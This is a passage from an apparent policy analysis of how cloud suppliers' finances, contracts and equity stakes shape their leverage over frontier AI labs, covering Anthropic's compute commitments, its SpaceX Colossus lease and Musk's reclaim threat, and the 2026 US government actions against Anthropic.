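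Some people who worry about AI would welcome any delay, whatever the supplier's motive, because it gives testers and governments more time. Shortages delayed some of OpenAI's releases, according to Altman. Their effect on training new models is harder to establish, because a lab short of chips can ration customers' use to protect its research. Tom's Hardware calculated that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66 per cent. During the same months, Anthropic was turning away demand for its existing models. Labs also learned to do more with each chip. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5.

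xAI offers the best support for the view that self-provisioning removes a brake. If Musk had accepted Oracle's timetable, xAI would probably have trained its next model later, and he built Colossus specifically to avoid that. But Oracle was not offering a slower schedule so that anyone could test Grok, and xAI could have spent the extra months training on the 24,000 chips it already rented.

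## How much cloud providers depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for revenue

Amazon and Microsoft gave up very little money when they cut off Parler and Unit 8200, but cutting off OpenAI or Anthropic would cost a supplier far more. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) attributes $730.4 billion of signed AI computing contracts to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic. The next largest buyer, Microsoft, has signed for $70.9 billion. These are face values that include upper limits a buyer may never reach, so they overstate what the labs are certain to pay.

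### Shares of backlog and revenue

A supplier's dependence on a lab can be measured as the lab's share of the supplier's revenue or of its backlog, which is revenue under contract but not yet earned.

| Supplier | Lab's share | Share of what | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI: almost 11% | Company revenue of $92.3 billion | Quarter to 30 September 2026 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI: 45% | Backlog of $625 billion | End of December 2025 |
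| Oracle | OpenAI: about 57% (estimate) | Backlog of $523 billion | End of November 2025 |
| Amazon | OpenAI and Anthropic: up to about 43% (estimate) | AWS backlog of $578 billion | End of September 2026 |
| Google | Anthropic: about 20% (estimate) | Cloud backlog of $561 billion | End of September 2026 |
| CoreWeave | No customer above about 35% | Backlog of $55.6 billion | End of September 2025 |

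Microsoft and CoreWeave gave their own percentages. The estimates divide the labs' known contracts by the supplier's total backlog.

Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the September quarter, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), a report on the company's filing of 28 October. It had earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June. The $10 billion includes both payments for Azure and a share of OpenAI's revenue, which Microsoft did not report separately. Azure's sales that quarter were $33.2 billion, so OpenAI accounted for at most about 30 per cent of them.

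The 45 per cent figure dates from January 2026. The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI* reports that when analysts asked about it, Hood pointed to the other 55 per cent, which came from a wide range of customers and had grown by 28 per cent. According to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026), Microsoft's backlog had risen to $677 billion by the end of September but had not grown since June.

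The other large clouds' dependence is harder to estimate. In July 2026 Cape Fear Advisors found that Google and Amazon reported their Anthropic deals in filings only as part of a larger total. AIStockWire puts Amazon's contracts with the two labs at $248 billion. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese-language report by 鲍 on Amazon's earnings call, puts the AWS backlog at $578 billion. These figures imply that the two labs account for about 43% of the backlog, but the true share is probably lower because the $248 billion includes computing that the labs have already used.

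La Gazette France's *La publicité ralentit chez Google* gives Google's cloud backlog as $561 billion, and Anthropic has promised Google at least $114.5 billion. Google's dependence could be much greater, because an earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment at $200 billion over five years, which would be 36 per cent of the backlog. Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that nobody outside the companies can tell whether the $114.5 billion and $200 billion figures cover the same agreements.

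Oracle's estimate is based on OpenAI's contract of about $300 billion. CoreWeave's 35 per cent limit understates its exposure to OpenAI, because some of the compute it sold to Microsoft also served OpenAI. Both companies' figures are about a year old.

### Why backlog is not revenue

A supplier records revenue only as it delivers the service. Suppose a lab signs a six-year contract worth $60 billion for a data centre that takes a year to build. The supplier's backlog rises by $60 billion on the day of signing, but the supplier records no revenue from the contract in the first year and then $12 billion a year for five years.

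Backlog also exaggerates the importance of customers who sign long contracts. Many ordinary cloud customers pay each month for what they use, so they add a lot to revenue but almost nothing to backlog. The labs' known contracts with AWS come to about $29 billion a year if spread evenly over their terms. That is about 16 per cent of AWS's current annual sales rate of $184 billion, compared with the labs' 43 per cent share of its backlog. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. If it does, the same contracts would make up about 8 per cent of sales by 2028, although the labs may spend more than they have promised.

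The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's contract with Oracle would run for about five years from 2027, averaging $60 billion a year. That is more than Oracle's entire revenue in the year to May 2025, which was about $57 billion.

Some backlog never becomes revenue. Martina Raveni, an analyst at research firm GlobalData, warns in IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) that "a large revenue backlog is not cash". Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They must spend tens of billions of dollars, mostly borrowed, before they can deliver what they have sold, and they may be unable to deliver it if lenders pull back.

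The cloud providers' backlog also depends on Anthropic's ability to pay, which in turn depends on demand from customers who have promised it very little. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), but its own customers had signed for only about $10.8 billion of future services by June 2026. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can leave with little or no notice.

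Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver everything. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue of about $46 billion. Anthropic's large cash reserves would cover the gap for a while, and its revenue is growing fast. Mowshowitz notes that its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so the rating agency sees more risk of default than with a typical large company.

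### Anthropic's minimum payments

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses their services. These minimums appeared in a confidential draft of its prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The public version, filed a month later, listed higher figures for two of the three minimums.

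| Supplier | Draft, September ($ billion) | Public filing, October ($ billion) | Period | Average per year ($ billion) | Share of supplier's cloud sales |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | April 2026 to July 2033 | About 16 | 13% |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | 11 | 6% |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | November 2026 to May 2033 | About 7 | 5% |

The last column compares the average yearly minimum with four times the supplier's cloud sales for the third quarter of 2026, as reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3*. Google's cloud sales include its office software and some chips sold to other data centres, so Anthropic's share of Google's computing rentals alone would be higher.

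The Google and Amazon contracts enforce minimum spending through a true-up, a payment that covers any shortfall. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic told investors. For example, if a lab promises to spend at least $10 billion a year but uses only $8 billion of computing, it pays for that computing plus a $2 billion true-up.

Take-or-pay contracts can reduce or eliminate what a lab saves by pausing work. Suppose a lab with a $10 billion minimum had planned to use $12 billion of computing, but stops a training run over a safety concern and uses only $9 billion. Its usage falls by $3 billion, but its bill falls by only $2 billion. If it had planned to use exactly $10 billion, stopping would have saved it nothing. The lab loses less under a contract that adds up usage over several years, because it can catch up later. A lab with unmet demand can also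 use the idle chips to serve paying customers, as Anthropic probably could in 2026. The contracts therefore weaken one financial reason to pause, but they don't force a lab to keep training.

Anthropic can end the three contracts early only if the supplier commits a material (serious) breach and does not fix it. Anthropic can also cancel the parts of the Microsoft contract that cover capacity Microsoft fails to deliver. AIStockWire reports that Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November kept these terms.

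Anthropic can leave its contracts with some smaller suppliers more easily. It can end its contract with the British company Nscale if Nscale misses delivery or availability targets, and Nscale can bill only for capacity that Anthropic has accepted. In total, AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and the cancellation terms for most of its contracts are not public.

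### Whether the clouds can suspend Anthropic

Press accounts of the filing describe in detail how Anthropic can leave Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but don't say when those companies can suspend Anthropic. Anthropic warned investors that its compute might be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" by suppliers, but this is not evidence of any particular contract clause.

The terms reported for other suppliers mostly concern delivery and payment. Neither Broadcom nor Anthropic can cancel their equipment leases unless there is a default. Either Anthropic or the cloud company Lambda can end $34.9 billion of their deal if Lambda does not secure a building lease in time. SpaceX can leave its contract on 90 days' notice after an initial period. None of these reported terms depends on how Anthropic trains or tests its models.

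Amazon's standard agreement let it suspend Parler immediately. Anthropic probably negotiated better terms, but its cloud providers are unlikely to have given up every right to suspend it. They would at least want protection against a customer that stopped paying or endangered their other customers.

If Amazon suspended Anthropic's service without a contractual reason and refused to restore it, Anthropic could argue that Amazon had committed a material breach and end the contract. Amazon could then lose its claim to the rest of Anthropic's minimum spending commitment, which would be about $88 billion after two years if spending were spread evenly.

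If Anthropic had broken a clear rule, Amazon might be able to stop serving it and still demand the minimum payment, depending on the contract's wording. A clause requiring specific safety tests would therefore allow a supplier to stop serving a lab that broke it, and could also protect the supplier's income if it did so.

### What a supplier loses by cutting off a lab

Take-or-pay contracts commit a lab to paying for compute even if it doesn't use it, but the supplier also commits itself when it builds a data centre for that lab. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports that Amazon has dedicated its Rainier campus to training and running Anthropic's models. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would have to find other customers for a very large site designed for Anthropic.

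Even the richest suppliers are spending more than they take in. Amazon had a cash outflow of $42.4 billion, after investment in property and equipment, in the year to September 2026 and attributed it mainly to AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had a cash outflow of $9.1 billion in the third quarter alone and issued $28.7 billion of debt, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has also committed to $1.08 trillion of payments, some due after 2031. La Gazette France adds that Google, which previously relied on its own data centres, has begun renting capacity from other companies to meet demand.

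These companies could still survive losing a large customer. Amazon made an operating profit of $28.1 billion in the third quarter. A smaller company that had borrowed to serve one lab might not survive.

Suppose a small cloud company borrows $20 billion to build a data centre for a lab that has agreed to pay $6 billion a year for five years. At 8 per cent interest, the company must pay its lenders about $5 billion a year. It cuts the lab off on the first day and gets no money from it. If compute is scarce, the company finds a new tenant after six months at the same rent. If there is a glut of compute, finding a tenant takes 18 months and the company has to accept $4 billion a year.

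| Over five years ($ billion, before running costs) | Keeps the lab | Cuts it off in a shortage | Cuts it off in a glut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rent received | 30 | 27 | 14 |
| Payments to lenders | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Left over | 5 | 2 | −11 |

If the company refuses the lab during the shortage, it loses more than half of the money it would have had left but can still repay its loan. If it refuses during the glut, it goes bankrupt unless someone rescues it.

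AI computing capacity appeared to be in short supply in late 2026. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers took the capacity almost as soon as it was ready. Amazon could probably have rented the chips Anthropic was using to other customers, though perhaps not the whole Rainier campus to a single customer.

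In EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026), Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, saw little near-term contract risk for the large clouds. He considered neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out computing, more exposed if the shortage eases, because they have expensive loans and need demand to continue. Raveni adds that chip makers have helped finance some neoclouds, so a fall in demand could hurt the chip makers, the neoclouds, and the neoclouds' customers and lenders at the same time.

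The large clouds would lose more than rent, because they also earn fees from selling Claude to their own customers. The fees Anthropic pays its sales partners, which include the three clouds, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on all its compute in the same six months, so these fees have become a substantial second source of income from the lab.

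### Shares without votes

Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic but have little formal say in running it. Amazon's investment could reach about $33 billion, according to both Mint and a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times. Bloomberg counts about $18 billion of that as already invested, while Mint counts $13 billion. The difference is probably the $5 billion of shares that Amazon agreed to buy in April 2026.

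| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---:|---:|
| Invested so far | About $18 billion | About $23 billion |
| Economic stake | About 9% | At least 6.6% |
| Limit on stake | 12% | 14.99% |

Each company can waive its own limit. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of notes that could convert into another 11 per cent of Anthropic, but converting them all would take it over the limit. Google can buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic goes public. Microsoft also owns shares. Observer, a New York news site, reports that Nvidia has committed $10 billion and that the chip maker AMD may buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic installs AMD's chips.

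Amazon has no votes or board seat at Anthropic, and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Amazon and Google both hold a non-voting class of shares that Anthropic reserves mainly for strategic business partners. These shares generally gain votes only when the owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. Waiving the limits would therefore give either company more of Anthropic's profits but no votes.

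Anthropic's cloud providers do not control the company. Once Anthropic lists, its seven founders will hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can generally elect a majority of the directors. Microsoft had much more power at OpenAI, where it could block changes to the company's structure and for a time had a board observer.

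Owning stakes in Anthropic gives Amazon and Google a reason not to harm it. If cutting off Anthropic's compute reduced its value by $100 billion, Amazon's 9 per cent stake would lose $9 billion, almost as much as the $11 billion that Anthropic must pay AWS in an average year. Changes in Anthropic's value already affect Amazon's accounts. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments.

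Amazon has some influence through the money it has not yet paid. It will pay the remaining $15 billion in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. Part of Google's further funding depends on revenue targets. That funding includes up to $20 billion that Anthropic can request until December 2030. Zinner reports that Anthropic had drawn none of it by the end of June.

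Amazon collects money from customers who use Claude through AWS and owes Anthropic a share. When Anthropic's notes to Amazon come due, Amazon can also keep some of that share as repayment, an arrangement called set-off. If Anthropic owed $3 billion on the notes and Amazon owed Anthropic $2 billion from sales, Amazon could keep the $2 billion and ask for only $1 billion in cash. This protects Amazon if Anthropic runs short of money, but it applies only when the notes mature, so Amazon cannot use it to withhold sales revenue whenever it disapproves of something Anthropic does.

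### Who has the upper hand

Veni Dhir, who runs corporate venture investing at ADP Ventures, told Observer that the owners of infrastructure were "the biggest guaranteed winners". About 80 per cent of the spending described in Anthropic's September draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic accepted these terms because it expected compute to limit how fast it could grow. It was evidently still willing to sign such contracts after the draft, since its minimum commitment to Microsoft had risen by more than 40 per cent by the public filing. Anthropic also told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient.

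The labs' size is one reason to think they have leverage over cloud providers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for almost nine-tenths of the contracts in AIStockWire's tracker, so a supplier that loses one of them has few comparable buyers left. Large customers can also divide their orders among rival suppliers, and OpenAI used its growing options to end its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft. Minimum payments protect a supplier only to the extent that the lab can pay them. If OpenAI could not pay Oracle in full, Oracle might have to accept less or wait longer, because it would be hard to find another tenant willing to spend $60 billion a year.

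Infrastructure owners have the stronger position when chips are scarce, when they have many other customers, and before they have built for a particular lab. Amazon, Google and Microsoft met most of these conditions in late 2026. The labs have the stronger position after a supplier has borrowed to build for them, especially if the chip shortage ends before the loan does. Oracle and the neoclouds are closest to that situation. The advantage can therefore shift from the supplier to the lab during a single contract.

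Neither kind of power has had much to do with safety in the terms made public so far. The three large clouds could afford to refuse to supply a lab on safety grounds. Anthropic's average minimum payments equal about 1 per cent of Amazon's total annual sales, 2 per cent of Microsoft's and 3 per cent of Google's. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, and the damage to those shares could deter them more than the lost rent.

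## Anthropic as a tenant of SpaceX

In May 2026 Anthropic started renting chips from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had bought his AI lab xAI in February, so Anthropic's new supplier was also training a competing model. Musk said SpaceX could take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, a threat that no other supplier has publicly made to a frontier lab.

### What the two companies agreed

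xAI had built its Colossus data centre in Memphis to avoid waiting for Oracle. By 2026 it had moved its training to a newer site, Colossus II, and Grok had too few users to fill the old one. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, cited an analyst's estimate that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares and wanted to show investors a famous cloud customer.

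Anthropic, by contrast, was badly short of compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take all of the original site, Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Two weeks later it extended the deal to newer chips in Colossus II. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that Anthropic used the capacity to raise subscribers' usage limits for Claude.

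SpaceX disclosed the price in its share prospectus on 20 May (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion over three years.

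Eight days later, Musk described a much shorter deal in a post reported in CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. He wrote that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years, and that the lease was for 180 days, with either side able to cancel on 90 days' notice "thereafter". He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the chips back if compute became very scarce.

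The two accounts can describe the same contract, since the payments would run to May 2029 if neither side cancelled, and Musk was describing how soon either could. SpaceX amended its prospectus on 1 June to say that either side could give notice after an initial three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Three months plus the 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so either could have left by early November 2026. Read literally, Musk's post put the 90 days on top of the 180, which would have kept both sides in the deal until early 2027. Six months at the full rate comes to $7.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, or a sixth of the headline figure.

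The deal then grew. In September, Reuters saw it capped at $84.5 billion in Anthropic's share-sale papers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). When Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October, the cap was $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that the right to leave on 90 days' notice remained, but both sides now had to wait longer before using it.

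| Where the terms appear | Monthly rent at full capacity | When either side may first give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, 20 May | $1.25 billion | No waiting period mentioned |
| Musk's post, 28 May | Not stated | After 180 days, read literally |
| SpaceX's amended prospectus, 1 June | $1.25 billion | After three months |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 26 October | About $3.1 billion, expected from December | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |

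The rent rises as SpaceX delivers more capacity, so the higher figure is not evidence that SpaceX raised its price per chip. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic would need until the second half of 2029 to spend $120.5 billion, which suggests that the companies moved the end date or set that maximum above what they expect Anthropic to spend.

Anthropic has committed to paying much less than the ceiling. By the same reckoning, one agreement could end in early April 2027 and the other at the end of May. Even if both lasted until the end of May, Anthropic would owe about $18.6 billion for the six months from December, roughly 15 per cent of the ceiling.

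### Where the harm clause came from

Around the time of Anthropic's announcement, Musk wrote in a reply on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI does things harmful to humanity. Roytburg reported the reply on 7 May. She noted that the press release contained no such right and that it was unclear whether the contract did, although her article still called it a "kill-switch clause". NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* described an alleged "Humanity Clause" in the contract. Neither article offers any evidence for a clause beyond Musk's words.

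The terms that Cape Fear Advisors and the press have reported from the two companies' filings include no such clause. The only exit right they include is the ordinary right to leave on 90 days' notice, which does not depend on Anthropic's conduct.

SpaceX did not publish the agreements with its prospectus. An American company must file an ordinary business contract if its business substantially depends on it. On 29 May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing these agreements. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on them, because it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models, and because either side could leave without penalty. The unpublished text could still contain a harm clause. It probably also contains an acceptable use policy, which Musk may have been describing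 loosely.

By November, Musk was relying on the ordinary right to terminate the contracts. He told the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November that the deals were fairly short, that either party could terminate them, and that he would do so if he felt Anthropic was doing something "really terrible for the world", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*.

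A separate harm clause would mainly let SpaceX take the chips back sooner, before January 2027 and without waiting 90 days. The ordinary exit would be of little use in an emergency, because in 90 days Anthropic could finish a large training run and copy the model to another company's machines.

### Who would judge the harm

Musk would apparently judge for himself whether there was harm. He has not defined harm, named anyone to check his judgment, or offered Anthropic an appeal.

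Elon Musk reversed his opinion of Anthropic within months. In February he called its Claude models "misanthropic and evil" and said they were biased against white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’*. In May, after spending time with Anthropic's senior staff, he wrote that nobody had set off his "evil detector". By July he was saying he had been wrong about the company.

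Musk's February complaint was about opinions he attributed to Claude, and the May reassurance was about the character of Anthropic's managers. Neither concerned how the models could be misused or how well Anthropic tested them. SpaceX had also found a use for its idle machines in the meantime, so it is hard to know how much the meetings changed his mind. NDTV worried that he could evict Anthropic if Claude became too "woke" for him. That is speculation, but his wording doesn't rule it out.

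SpaceX has one advantage over Amazon or a card network as a judge, because its engineers build large models and could competently test Claude through the public product. But they would not normally see Anthropic's unreleased models or internal test results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has better access. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees access to internal tools and systems. However, METR cannot switch off any chips, and Musk has not said that he would consult it before SpaceX switched any off.

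If SpaceX took the chips back early, Anthropic could sue, and SpaceX would have to show that Anthropic had broken a specific term of the contract. AWS could do that easily when it suspended Parler, because Parler did not deny that violent posts were on its network. A court would find it much harder to decide whether an AI model had harmed humanity. Once the waiting periods end in 2027, SpaceX can end the contract by giving notice, without proving a breach, and Anthropic will have no claim of breach to contest.

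### What a cutoff would cost

SpaceX's report for the third quarter of 2026 shows that an unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 34.5 per cent of its revenue of about $14.6 billion. Bloomberg reported on 29 October that the customer was Anthropic. No SpaceX filing since the June prospectus names Anthropic, but the figures are consistent with Bloomberg's report. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the customer paid about $1.68 billion a month, which is between the rent in the June terms and the rent due from December.

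That share should rise. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic will pay $9.3 billion a quarter. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that Google also rents chips from SpaceX, at $920 million a month from October. If the rest of SpaceX's revenue stays at its third-quarter level, Anthropic will supply about 43 per cent of the total and the two tenants together about 56 per cent. This is consistent with *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026), which reported in late November that SpaceX made more than half its money from renting compute to the two companies, while Musk sidelined SpaceX projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. By contrast, Parler and Unit 8200 each brought in well under 1 per cent of their supplier's revenue.

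Most of the lost rent would also be lost profit, because SpaceX has already paid for the buildings and the chips. The analyst Roytburg interviewed said electricity was the only large running cost.

How much SpaceX would lose from a cutoff depends on what else it could do with the capacity. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers. If that is right, it could sign one during the three-month notice period and might lose very little. But SpaceX had a reason to say so, because it did not want to file the contracts. The rent at the time was also less than half of what Anthropic is due to pay from December. The claim that SpaceX could use the capacity itself looks doubtful for Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres.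 SpaceX would have more use for the chips it rents out at Colossus II, where it trains its next model, Grok 5.

Anthropic would suffer too. At the full rate, it will pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, more than the combined average yearly minimums it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It could not replace that much capacity in 90 days during a shortage. But it would keep its other suppliers, so it could continue training models and pass much of the loss on to customers by tightening limits on Claude. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google's cloud business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead.

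Musk has also weakened his threat. SpaceX released Grok 4.5 on 8 July to compete with Anthropic's newest models, and people speculated that SpaceX would end the Colossus 1 lease. The next day Musk promised never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", and gave examples of his companies helping competitors, such as launching their satellites at fair prices. The promise isn't binding, but if he keeps it, Anthropic has little to fear from a cutoff and little reason to change a model to avoid one. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg quotes, gave the deal an 80 per cent chance of lasting two years and attributed the remaining risk to Musk's habit of changing his mind.

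### Ending the deal to raise the price

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thinks SpaceX should use its right to end the agreement to make money. On a podcast released on 8 November, he argued that SpaceX could end it when data centres became scarcer and offer Anthropic the same machines at two to three times the price, and that Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. He expected newly elected Democratic governors to cause the scarcity by withdrawing tax breaks for data centres and slowing their construction, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*.

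Musk replied that the clause "works both ways" because SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap. He wanted neither party to complain about its losses.

Both men describe the same bargain under different market conditions. The table again assumes an equal split of the surplus, and its figures for today are hypothetical, chosen so that the result matches the real rent.

| Hypothetical monthly figures ($ billion) | Today | Scarcer compute | Plentiful compute |
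|---|---:|---:|---:|
| What SpaceX's next-best tenant would pay | 2.5 | 5 | 1 |
| What it would cost Anthropic to manage without SpaceX | 3.7 | 8 | 2 |
| Rent after renegotiation | 3.1 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Palihapitiya's doubling is therefore possible, but only if other customers would pay far more than they do now. Tripling the rent would take it to about $112 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic might prefer to give up some of the capacity.

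SpaceX cannot give notice until 2027, and Anthropic expects chips from other suppliers that year, including a first gigawatt from AMD in the first half. Cape Fear Advisors suggests that Colossus could then be the first capacity Anthropic drops, since Anthropic would rather run machines it is already committed to paying for. When speculation that Anthropic might leave came up at the DealBook Summit, Musk said the company had told him the opposite. He said it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, which is more than thirty times the power of Colossus 1.

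The right to exit also lowers the financial cost of caution for Anthropic. Unlike its take-or-pay contracts with the big clouds, the SpaceX agreements will let it stop paying after early 2027 if it gives three months' notice. Musk said Anthropic had to plan for a worst case in which severe limits on AI left it unable to use the chips, and the exit would help it then.

### A rival's power as oversight

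SpaceX has leverage over the terms of Anthropic's lease. It asked for a short lease and got one, and in 2027 it will be able to reopen negotiations on the price. There is no public evidence that it has used the chips to influence Anthropic's conduct, and neither company has described a change to Anthropic's training, testing or releases that SpaceX requested. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice from August, but it signed larger agreements instead.

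In the table's scarce market, asking Anthropic to delay a risky model instead of raising the rent would also cost SpaceX $3.4 billion a month.

A landlord that is also a rival has a further reason to make the wrong decision. Suppose Anthropic had a dangerous but lucrative model and SpaceX had no competing product ready. SpaceX would profit by saying nothing and collecting the rent. If Anthropic's model were safe but taking customers from Grok, SpaceX could gain by calling it harmful. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a sincere warning from a commercial one, and Anthropic could dismiss either as an attack by a competitor.

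Taking the chips back might not reduce the danger from AI either. SpaceX could use the capacity in Colossus II to train Grok, so one lab would slow down while another sped up. Musk originally wanted a short lease because SpaceX might need the compute itself. His record with Grok also makes him poorly qualified to judge other labs, since xAI banned Grok from undressing real people in photographs only after governments intervened.

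The power to reclaim the chips could still be useful in an extreme case. If Anthropic caused obvious public harm, Musk might cut off its compute, as Amazon cut off Parler's web hosting, and he would not need a regulator's permission or a court order. His objection would be easier to believe if SpaceX showed its evidence to an independent evaluator and did not use the reclaimed chips for its own models. It could rent them to a customer outside AI instead, but few such customers need hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

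## The US government's actions against Anthropic in 2026

The US government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In June, the Commerce Department restricted access to its two newest models, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone. Anthropic was renting nearly all its compute at the time, so officials could have tried to control the company through its suppliers.

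### The dispute over permitted uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon made a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history, most of which neither side disputes.

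In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance but dropped most of the others. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. He also said he might instead declare the company essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

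Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### What the ban could have done to Anthropic's compute

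Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors that share, with Oracle, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion through 2028. Hegseth's post, read literally, would have made each of the three choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A company that chose the Pentagon would have had to stop renting chips to Anthropic and stop selling Claude to its own customers.

The formal designations, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, were much narrower. He used two laws:

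- Section 3252 of the military procurement code, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a risky supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops.
- The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives a similar power with a broader definition of risk. Under it, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

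Both laws concern what the military buys, directly or through its contractors. Amazon's engineers could not have used Claude to write software for the Pentagon. But when Amazon rents chips to Anthropic, Anthropic is the buyer, and the deal puts no Anthropic product into a military system. The designations therefore gave the government no power over Anthropic's compute.

In court the government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. But it never withdrew the ban, and its lawyer would not agree to an order blocking it. Judge Rita Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by giving future contracts to other companies.

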